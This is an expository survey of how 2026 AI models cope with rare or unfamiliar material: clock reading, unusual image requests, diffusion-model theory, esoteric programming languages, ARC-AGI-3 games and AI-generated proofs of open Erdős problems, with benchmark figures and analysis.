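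Instructions helped less. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 2.7. GPT-4.1's accuracy at counting animal legs rose from 10% to 61% when the prompt included a labelled example of a five-legged animal and a hint that the next one was unusual too. But a model given that hint could often get the answer right by adding one to the normal number.

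More knowledge can make the problem worse. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual answer 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Three models specially trained to point at or count objects averaged 36% accuracy, about twice the average of the five leading models in the main test.

### Reading clocks

Clocks are a useful comparison because no time is more normal than another, but some times are much more common in photographs. Advertisers, for example, usually set watches to about ten past ten. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of real clock images and 51% of synthetic ones, though that was rarely correct.

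Models also make errors of perception. In experiments described by IEEE Spectrum, they struggled to judge the direction of clock hands, especially unusually shaped ones, and mistakes in recognising the hands led to larger errors in judging their direction. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (Fu, González and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the cause is probably a lack of training images of clocks showing different times.

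The two causes can reinforce each other. An expectation has more influence when the evidence against it is weak, as in the earlier example of GPT-4 reading "owl" as "own". A model that can barely detect a clock's hands may therefore answer 10:10, even if the same expectation would not affect a model that detects them clearly.

Model scores on ClockBench, a test of clock reading, have risen rapidly from a low start. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro led at launch with 13.3% and GPT-5 scored 8.4%. People read 89.1% of the clocks correctly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the best model's later score at 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, identifies that model as GPT-5.4 High and reports a score of 50.6%.

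Some of this change may not reflect better models. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a leaderboard from before GPT-5.4, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 18.9% instead of 13.3%, so the test or its settings may have changed. It also lists the ordinary version of Qwen 3-VL at 39.4% and the reasoning version at 14.4%. Reasoning evidently does not guarantee better clock reading, perhaps because it cannot correct a misread hand unless the model looks at the picture again. These scores measure only accuracy, so they don't show how confident the models were.

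### How many examples does a rare object need?

The frequency effects found in text also appear in image models. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied 24 image generators and ten versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. "Zero-shot" here means the models received no training examples for the particular test, but the objects in it could still have been common in their training data.

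The researchers counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training sets. For the main count, a concept had to appear in the caption, and an automatic tagger had to find it in the picture. CLIP's accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of this count:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f,$$

where f is the number of matching pictures and a and b depend on the model and test. Gaining d points therefore takes 10^(d/b) times as many pictures. Suppose b is 10 points and a model recognises an object 40% of the time after 1,000 pictures. It would need 100,000 pictures to reach 60% and 10 million to reach 80%. The relation must flatten eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

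Collecting a larger sample of the web is an inefficient way to meet this need. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in every training set, and largely the same concepts were common in each, so most of the additional pictures would show concepts that are already common. Udandarao and colleagues also tested 40 CLIP models on 290 rare concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures in 1,000 classes, though the gap was smaller for more capable models.

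The trend remained when the researchers removed 50 million training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures, so near-copies do not explain it. But they compared different concepts instead of varying the frequency of one concept, and rarer concepts may also be harder to recognise. For example, a species of snake is harder to identify than a snake. For the image generators, the main analysis scored how attractive the pictures were, and an attractive picture can still show the wrong thing. The researchers report similar trends for other measures, including human ratings.

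### Asking for an unusual picture

Asking for a wine glass filled to the brim is a well-known test for image generators. Photographs usually show wine glasses partly full, so the generator has to combine a familiar object with an unusual fill level. Asking for a clock that shows 7:25 is a similar test if most clocks in the training data show 10:10.

There seems to be no systematic published test of the leading 2026 image generators on such requests, but older ones have failed on some of them. Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, and it often drew the usual four. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards in new colours but had difficulty doing the same with pandas. It changed the colour of the background or the lighting instead, probably because the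 pandas in its training data were all black and white.

Generators can also produce pictures of kinds that were probably rare in their training data. Vo and colleagues made their altered animals by asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to add a leg to the animal in an existing picture. They started with 100 animals and got acceptable results for 91 after people selected the best images. Editing a picture and choosing among attempts is easier than getting the right picture on the first request, but the model could evidently depart from the common image.

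*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) proposes a way to specify angles in a prompt and tests it on clocks in 20 styles, eight of them withheld from training. The researchers checked the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and ItsAboutTime, a system built for reading clocks. Using several readers makes sense because a vision-language model that misreads a clock could mark a correct picture as wrong.

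### Combining shape, colour and size

Okawa and colleagues studied these failures in small diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. They trained the models to draw large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. Each request was a three-digit code for shape, colour and size, so misunderstood wording could not cause errors. They then tested the models on the combinations missing from training, such as small blue triangles.

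The models learned the training combinations first. Combinations one change away from the training data, such as small blue circles, followed at around the 20th pass through the data. Small blue triangles, which are two changes away, appeared at around the 40th. The models had learned to control shape and size earlier, but still tended to draw in red, the most common training colour.

A combination fails if any one of its parts fails. Okawa and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a fixed chance p of learning each skill at every training step and never forgets one. If it learns the skills independently, the probability that it has all n of them after t steps is

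$$P=\bigl(1-(1-p)^t\bigr)^n.$$

With p = 5%, this gives:

| Training steps | One skill | Three skills | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 1% |
| 60 | 95% | 87% | 62% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

A request that combines ten skills can therefore seem impossible for a long time and then become feasible quite quickly, even though each skill improves smoothly. Part of this suddenness comes from the scoring. Okawa and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right, and adding them would have made the score rise more gradually. Multiplying is reasonable, since a large blue triangle does not satisfy a request for a small one.

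The models failed when the training data did not let them separate two attributes. In one experiment, a particular value in the code appeared only in examples of small triangles. The models then drew small triangles whenever the code included that value, even when it also specified a circle. Fine-tuning on the missing combinations did not fix this, and sometimes made the models forget what they had already learned. In DataAlchemy, the letter-string experiment, by contrast, a few new examples quickly repaired the failures.

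The experiment suggests why pandas and wine glasses might be difficult. If pandas are always black and white in training, a generator can fit the data without representing their shape and colour separately. But large generators are trained on many more objects that appear in different colours, and may learn a general way to recolour things. Okawa and colleagues found part of the same learning pattern in photographs of faces, but they caution against applying their results directly to large models.

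### Pictures as mosaics

Okawa and colleagues explain when a generator learns to combine attributes, but not how it assembles a new picture. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) ask why diffusion models make new pictures at all, since a model that learned its task perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures.

To generate a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that makes the picture more probable. For a finite set of training pictures x₁, x₂ and so on, the ideal direction for a noisy picture x is

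$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_i W_i(x)\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i-x\bigr).$$

Here ᾱ_t rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished picture, and W_i is the probability that x is a noisy version of training picture x_i. Each training picture pulls x towards itself in proportion to this probability. As x moves closer to one training picture, that picture's probability and pull both increase, until x becomes a copy of it.

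Kamb and Ganguli show that two limits on the network can prevent this. A convolutional network computes the change to each pixel from nearby pixels only, and it applies the same rule across the picture. The best such network compares the small patch around each pixel with patches from anywhere in the training pictures. One part of the new picture can then move towards a patch from one training picture while a distant part moves towards a patch from another, producing a mosaic of familiar patches.

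The theory's simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. If patches are three by three pixels, the theory allows any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule, because at least six of the nine pixels in every patch match the centre. Neither training picture contains a stripe, but the number of possible stripe patterns grows exponentially with the width of the picture.

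The theory also predicts which images particular networks will generate. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their equations and to networks trained on small pictures of digits, clothes, faces and objects. The predictions typically explained about 90% to 96% of the variation in pixel values, depending on the network and the dataset.

The same mechanism produces extra limbs. The patches are large at first, when the overall layout forms, but fewer than about five pixels wide near the end. At that stage, distant parts of a garment can turn into sleeves or trouser legs without any information about how many there already are. Suppose, for simplicity, that three places could each become a trouser leg, independently and with probability two-thirds. The picture would have exactly two legs only 44% of the time, and three legs 30% of the time. Both the trained networks and the theory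 produced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves.

Drawing trousers with three legs is almost the opposite of the error with the Audi logo. The generator added a leg that nobody asked for, whereas it drew the logo with the usual number of rings even though the prompt asked for a different number. The mosaic theory explains the extra leg, but not why a generator fails to follow part of a prompt.

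Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. The theory explained about 77% of the variation for a network with attention, compared with 48% for the assumption that the network copies training pictures. The attention network often turned a similar mosaic into a more coherent object. The theory may therefore explain some errors in larger generators, but Kamb and Ganguli did not test models that follow text prompts.

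### What would it mean for a generator to be confident?

None of these studies measured the calibration of an image generator. The probability that the model gives a finished picture would be a poor indicator of whether the wine glass is full, because it depends on every detail of the pixels, just as the probability of a sentence depends on its exact wording.

For image generators, the closest equivalent to a text model's confidence is agreement between samples. If a researcher requested 50 pictures of a wine glass filled to the brim and 45 showed a half-full glass, the generator would be consistently wrong about the wine level. This would resemble a confident failure, though the result would depend on the sampling settings and on how accurately someone judged the pictures.

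Kamb and Ganguli's equations contain another kind of confidence, the probability that a patch came from a particular training patch. By the end of generation, this probability is close to 100% for a single training patch at almost every pixel. That makes the picture sharp, but it does not show that the patches belong together. The model can produce the trousers with three legs even when the probability is this high for every patch.

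The comparison with text fails when a request has no single right answer. Many different pictures fit "a dog in a park", so variation among them doesn't show that the model is uncertain. A picture also isn't a factual claim unless someone presents it as accurate, so a five-legged dog may be a mistake or what the user wanted.

A diffusion model also has no built-in equivalent of "I don't know", because it normally produces a picture whatever the request. A chat assistant connected to the generator could check the picture and try again. But if the assistant has the weakness that Vo and colleagues found, it might count four rings on a logo that has five and reject a correct picture.

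## Can models handle an unfamiliar language or game when they can test their attempts?

The strongest models of 2026 can often handle an unfamiliar programming language or game if they can test their attempts, see the results and remember what they learned. Some of the same models did very badly without those conditions, and weaker models gained much less from them. The evidence comes from tests on rare programming languages and on video games without instructions. Both sets of tests measured success, and the game tests also counted moves, but neither measured confidence.

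### Five rare programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on five esoteric programming languages, which are languages designed as puzzles, jokes or experiments rather than for everyday work. In principle, each can express any computation that Python can. The table gives the number of public projects tagged with each language on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the best score any model achieved with any form of prompting.

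| Language | How a program works | Tagged projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary commands and named variables | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Execution moves in four directions across a grid of characters | 86 | 11.2% |
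| Unlambda | Functions apply to other functions, without variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | Characters in a play do arithmetic through dialogue | 11 | 2.5% |

Sharma and Chopra use the counts as a substitute for the unpublished training data. The counts date from May 2026 and are too low because tagging is optional, but Sharma and Chopra counted every language the same way.

The test has 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to finding the survivor of a counting-out game. Each model received documentation for the language, and a program had to produce exactly the right output in all six test cases. Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, all without tools or web access.

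GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. The best result in a rare language was 9 out of 80, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, and no model solved any problem above the easiest level in the rare languages. The models could evidently produce the right algorithms but could not express them in those languages.

### Examples, retries and feedback

Adding three solved examples to the prompt made almost no difference. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Their results table implies an even smaller gain, from 26 solutions without examples to 31 with them, out of 2,000 attempts.

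More attempts did not help much either. GPT-5.4 solved 8.8% of the Befunge-98 problems at least once in eight tries, compared with 5.0% in a single try. In another condition, the models could revise a program up to five times after seeing what the interpreter, the software that runs the code, had produced. This feedback showed the inputs, the expected outputs and any error messages. GPT-5.4 got its best scores in this condition, but they were only 9 out of 80 in Befunge-98 and 5 out of 80 in Brainfuck.

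The type of error varied between languages. When GPT-5.4 worked without examples or feedback, only 15–20% of its Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs had invalid syntax. Many of the others ran but gave the wrong output, for instance because a pointer was one memory cell off. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of its programs failed before they ran. Sharma and Chopra conclude that a model with some exposure to a language learns to write valid code but cannot reliably translate an algorithm into it, while a model with less exposure does not learn the syntax.

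The project counts only partly support this. Whitespace has more tagged projects than Befunge-98, yet the models never produced a valid Whitespace program. Shakespeare has the fewest projects, but the models did slightly better in it than in Whitespace or Unlambda. The counts are too small to rank the languages reliably, and the languages also differ in how hard they are to write.

### The same problems with an agent's tools

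Sharma, Thorat and Chopra returned to four of the languages in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), this time testing coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands in a loop. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run programs on its own test inputs without limit and submit up to three programs per problem for grading against six hidden tests. The grader reported how many tests a program passed, but not the inputs or the expected outputs. The table shows the share of problems each agent solved in its first session. Two further sessions gave similar results.

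| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
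| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems. In the first study, its best total with feedback on the same four languages was 16. Additional training is unlikely to explain the difference, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and both studies used it at the same reasoning setting.

The agents also differed far more than they do on familiar work. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to Python projects, the same six scored between 73.0% and 79.6%. A user choosing among them by those scores could hardly have predicted how differently they cope with an unfamiliar language.

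### Programs that write programs

The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it themselves. They then tested and corrected the Python programs. Sharma and colleagues call this approach metaprogramming, and nothing in the instructions suggested it.

Adding two integers in Brainfuck shows why testing helps. Brainfuck reads the digit 5 as the character code 53, so a program must convert each digit to a number, handle minus signs and carrying, and convert the result back into characters. Memory cells have no names, and each can hold a value of at most 255. Even copying a number takes commands such as `[->+>+<<]>>[-<<+>>]`, which moves the number into two other cells and then moves one of the copies back. One misplaced arrow makes all the commands after it act on the wrong cells.

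Opus first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a 24,500-byte program, which passed all six. In Python, Opus could name a cell "carry", for example, and have the generator produce the arrow commands that move between cells. It could also reuse the same functions in later problems.

To test how much this mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the agents write the target language directly. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29 and Opus from 64 to 27. Scores in Befunge-98 also fell sharply. Python was not essential. When the agents had to write their Brainfuck generators in JavaScript, GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems and Opus 63. With Rust, GPT-5.4 solved 79 and Opus 55.

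The ban may overstate the effect of metaprogramming because the researchers enforced it by removing access to the command line, which may also have prevented the agents from doing other things, such as running their own test scripts. Metaprogramming also does not account for the whole improvement since the first study. Without generators, GPT-5.4 still solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with 5 when it could revise each program five times. This part of the gain may have come from more opportunities to test and from files that carried over between problems.

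### Advice and helper code

Weaker agents might not have thought of writing a generator. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them written advice, drawn from Opus's work, to build a generator from reusable parts and test it locally. In a further condition, the agents also received a small library of helper code for assigning memory cells, doing decimal arithmetic, printing numbers and simulating Befunge-98. The library contained no solutions to the test problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

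| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone helped very little. With the helper code, Sonnet matched Opus's unaided score in Brainfuck and GPT-5.4 mini came close, so both could combine ready-made parts, but Haiku could not. However, the helper code handled decimal arithmetic and printing, which are much of what makes Brainfuck difficult. The remaining work was closer to ordinary Python, so the gain does not show that the agents had become better at adapting to an unfamiliar language.

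Extra testing also helped only some agents. Sharma and colleagues allowed 3, 5, 15, 30 or unlimited local runs per problem. Opus improved with more runs in both languages, and Sonnet improved in Befunge-98, but Haiku stayed near the bottom throughout. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of being right, at least one of 30 attempts would succeed 79% of the time. Haiku's flat scores suggest that its chance was close to zero on most problems, or that it kept making the same mistake.

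Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with roughly half as many output tokens as Sonnet used, so stronger agents did not succeed merely by writing more. Opus found a reusable method earlier and then needed fewer tokens for the later problems.

### Does scarcity explain the failures?

GPT-5.4's score in Whitespace rose from 0% to 100% with no change to its training data, so a shortage of Whitespace code in that data cannot have made the language impossible for it to use.

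The required output format is a more likely obstacle. In the first study, models put visible characters in their Whitespace programs, including English introductions, even when the prompt told them to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Sharma and Chopra state in one appendix that the language ignores visible characters and in another that the interpreter rejects them. Either would cause problems, because even if the letters were ignored, the spaces between English words would count as commands. Splitting text into tokens was not the cause, because the models could reproduce a correct program when the researchers gave them one.

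The solved examples suggest the same thing. Sharma and Chopra say that these did not reveal answers to the test, but their appendix lists the examples under the numbers of test problems, such as adding two integers. If the list is accurate, every model failed to reproduce a Whitespace program that was already in its prompt, which would be more a failure to output the right characters than a failure to understand the language.

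An agent can avoid the problem with a short script that writes the characters to a file. It is unclear how often the agents did so. Sharma and colleagues write in their paper that Whitespace programs must come from a generator because ordinary editing tends to corrupt them, but on the project's website they say that the agents solve Whitespace without a generator and that the ban barely affected the agents' scores.

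The agents also did not score consistently higher in the languages with more public code. Averaged over the six agents, scores were 84% in Whitespace, 48% in Shakespeare, 48% in Befunge-98 and 35% in Brainfuck, which has by far the most tagged projects of the four. Whitespace has built-in commands for arithmetic and for reading and printing numbers, while Brainfuck requires programmers to build these from single steps. Once an agent can produce valid code and test it, the language's design seems to matter more than these differences in the amount of public code.

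Scarce training data could still explain much of the gap between Python and all the rare languages, and it may be why models need documentation and tests to use those languages. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect. They suggest inventing small languages of equal complexity and varying how much of each a model trains on, to separate the effect of scarcity from that of difficulty.

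### Games without instructions

Programming languages come with documentation, but ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from March 2026, tests models on games that do not explain their rules, their controls or how to win. François Chollet, a researcher who argues that intelligence means acquiring new skills efficiently, designed the benchmark with ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 135 games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable objects, and tried not to imitate existing games. They published 25 games as examples. The other 110 are private and have harder, mostly different rules.

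The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and a model needs a, the model's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 would score 1%, but the test stops a model once it uses five times as many actions as a person. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level provides a fifteenth of the score. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, just within the action limit, would score about 0.27%. A score below 1% therefore means the model made almost no progress.

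At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. The designers say that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two completed every level, so the 100% figure does not mean that everyone can solve every game.

### What the replays show

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces to find reasons for the low scores. On the private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. For each public game, the analysts wrote a winning strategy and asked coding agents to compare it with the models' reasoning. People then checked the findings. The analysts describe three patterns.

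The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out how it served the goal. In a game called cd82, the player has to rotate a container and dip it in paint to recreate a picture shown at the top left. Opus knew which key rotated the container by its fourth action, and by its sixth it had seen another key pour or dip the paint. It never combined the two observations into a plan, and it scored 0%.

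Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 interpreted cd82 as a game about sand or flooding areas with colour. In ls20, where the solution depends on key combinations, it tried to play Breakout. The models' reasoning also mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Pong and several other games. These comparisons led the models to use actions testing rules the games did not have, although such comparisons can supply useful ideas.

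Finally, a model could win a level without understanding why. In ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The level was easy enough for it to win anyway. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

Winning the first level was poor evidence for the teleport theory. If the same clicks would win under either theory, Bayes' rule says the win should not change the odds between them. Suppose those odds are 7 to 3 in favour of the teleport theory, and a click on a target in the second level has a 95% chance of working under that theory and a 10% chance under the correct theory. One failed click changes the odds to 7 × 0.05 against 3 × 0.90, or roughly 1 to 8. With these invented numbers, a player who treated each click as a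 test could quickly discover the mistake.

ARC Prize says Opus formed a "confident-but-wrong theory", whereas GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including some correct ones, but did not commit to them. In ka59, for example, GPT-5.5 recognised the two targets and the second character that the player can control, but never used this to make a plan. Opus's behaviour resembles a confident failure, but the analysts inferred its confidence from what it wrote and did, without asking it for a probability. GPT-5.5's official runs returned no reasoning traces, so its reasoning came from a separate mode that prompted it to explain itself.

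### Did the models forget what they had learned?

In July 2026, OpenAI offered another explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The company pointed out that ARC Prize's harness, the software around a model that determines what it sees, remembers and can run, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

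The second limit takes effect early because a grid of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation can hold at most about 42 grids. In the game ar25, Opus 4.7 discovered an important new rule at step 227 and then gradually adopted rules that did not exist. By step 227, most of its earlier observations would have been gone from the conversation.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two changes. The model kept its private reasoning, and when the conversation grew too long, the software summarised it instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. The company estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the public games are easier than the private ones. It does not report how much each change contributed.

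ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness so that models from different companies would be tested under the same conditions. In September 2026, it reported results for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning state and summarises long conversations. The scores below are for private games.

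| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Preserving the model's state mattered more than increasing its reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Even without reasoning, the score rose by 61.5 points, which is puzzling because there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. Summarising the conversation, or some other part of the preserved state, may account for much of that gain.

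### Misleading analogies or lost memory?

Nobody seems to have replayed the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 games with better memory, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each cause contributed to their failure. GPT-5.6 Sol originally scored roughly 35 points below the estimated human average, and OpenAI's two changes raised its score by 25 points. The Provider Adapter removed nearly all of the remaining gap for Astra. Lost memory was therefore a major limit on these later models.

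The lack of preserved reasoning may not have been the main limit on the earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, against 0.4% for GPT-5.5, and Astra then reached 62.7% with only its own notes to rely on. Because scores improved this much without preserved reasoning, the earlier models must also have lacked some other ability. Better note-taking may explain part of the improvement, since ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise and compact.

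The memory explanation also fits GPT-5.5's failure better than Opus's. GPT-5.5 kept switching between theories that the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong, as one might expect from a model that has to interpret the game afresh at every turn. Opus kept the same theory of ka59 for many turns, so it had not forgotten it. Lost reasoning may still have contributed, since a note can preserve a conclusion without the doubts or evidence behind it. In cd82, Opus made both key observations within six actions, too early for the character limit to have removed them, although the harness had already deleted its private reasoning.

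In one experiment, Opus 4.6's performance depended heavily on the game. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let the model search its own history by running Python code. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that this raised Opus's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting, because researchers had developed such harnesses on three public games.

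One could separate the causes by running an older model with and without its reasoning preserved and counting how often it acts on rules borrowed from another game. If preserving the reasoning made these errors rare, forgetting would be their main cause. If the score rose but the errors stayed common, mistaken analogies would be a separate problem from forgetting.

Training on similar games could also explain some of the rise in scores. The benchmark's designers believe that developers have already trained their models on large amounts of material resembling the two earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They kept most of the new games private to make this harder, but a company could still generate similar games and train on them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this for Astra, and such training could not explain the difference in scores between the two harnesses, because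 both used the same model.

### Familiar parts, checked against new rules

In both cases, the successful models turned an unfamiliar task into one they could already handle. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 wrote generators in a familiar programming language. Astra used its own compact notation to record game states and plans. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms.

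Astra went further in a separate test in which it could run code. In a maze game called tu93, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added the rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Route-finding algorithms are standard, but Astra had to infer the rules of the game it applied them to. This is recombination in a broad sense, and it worked in a game very different from any single familiar one.

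GPT-5.5 also reused familiar parts when it tried to play Breakout in ls20, so reuse alone does not explain the successes. The successful models were better at using feedback to reject parts that did not fit, and memory let them keep the ones that did. Haiku had the same feedback as Opus, and the library gave it suitable parts, but it still failed.

Feedback works especially well in these tests because the rules are deterministic. The same program always gives the same output, so one failed run can disprove a theory. Random outcomes would require many more trials. For example, a player would need about 100 tries to distinguish an action that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% of the time by two standard errors.

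Testing also carried little risk. An agent could run a faulty Brainfuck program without doing any harm, and a bad move in a game only slightly reduced the agent's efficiency. The results provide less evidence about tasks in which an error does serious harm or its effects take months to appear. Even low-risk tests can mislead if the agent chooses the wrong inputs. Sharma and colleagues note that hand-written Brainfuck often passed an agent's own quick checks and then failed on cases the agent had not considered.

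These results don't show whether the models knew when they were likely to be wrong. Opus left 16 Brainfuck problems unsolved and was told to use all three submissions on each, so it may have submitted as many as 48 wrong programs. The later submissions are weak evidence of its confidence, because the rules required them. The first submission to each problem would be better evidence, since an agent with unlimited test runs can wait until it believes its program is right. Researchers could measure confidence directly by asking the model, before each first submission, how likely its program is to pass. In the games, they could ask a model to predict the result of its next action and state how sure it is, then check whether its confidence falls when a new level changes the rules.

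## How reliable is recombination on problems nobody has solved?

The strongest models of 2026 can combine known methods into correct proofs of problems that nobody had solved before, but they fail on most such problems. A system whose proofs are not checked externally may accept more wrong proofs than right ones. In fields where results can't be checked quickly, the evidence consists mostly of ratings. Most studies measure only one or two of three easily confused rates: how often an output is new, how often it is correct, and how often the model can tell whether it is correct. In the mathematical studies, the closest thing to a measure of confidence is a system's own verdict that a proof is right.

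### Why open problems make a good test

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. It can still draw on published theorems and techniques, so a success may show that it recombined them correctly. In mathematics, software can check every step of a proof if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language designed for this.

Many of these tests use problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. A problem marked "open" there may already have a solution that Bloom does not know about. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that Bloom had missed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten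 problems for which GPT-5 found published solutions.

GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs for several Erdős problems in January 2026. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of them, number 397, had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another, number 728, was open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it.

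### Seven hundred conjectures

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a system based on Google's Gemini, on 700 conjectures marked open on Bloom's site. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language and used a model to check them. Mathematicians then graded most of the proofs that passed.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Conjectures tried | 700 |
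| Solutions accepted by the system's own verifier | 212 |
| Accepted solutions that people graded | 200 |
| Flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |

The verifier accepted these solutions as correct, so the 137 flawed ones, 68.5% of those graded, are the confident failures. Its acceptance was therefore poor evidence that a proof was right. The 68.5% figure is not a calibration error, because the verifier gave a verdict rather than a probability.

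A fairly good verifier can still accept more wrong proofs than correct ones. If Aletheia wrote one proof for each conjecture and the 12 ungraded solutions were like the others, about 67 of the 212 accepted proofs were technically correct and 145 were wrong. At least 67 of the 700 proofs were then correct, so at most 633 were wrong, and the verifier rejected no more than about 77% of them. Wrong proofs were so common that, even after these rejections, they outnumbered correct ones among the accepted proofs by about two to one.

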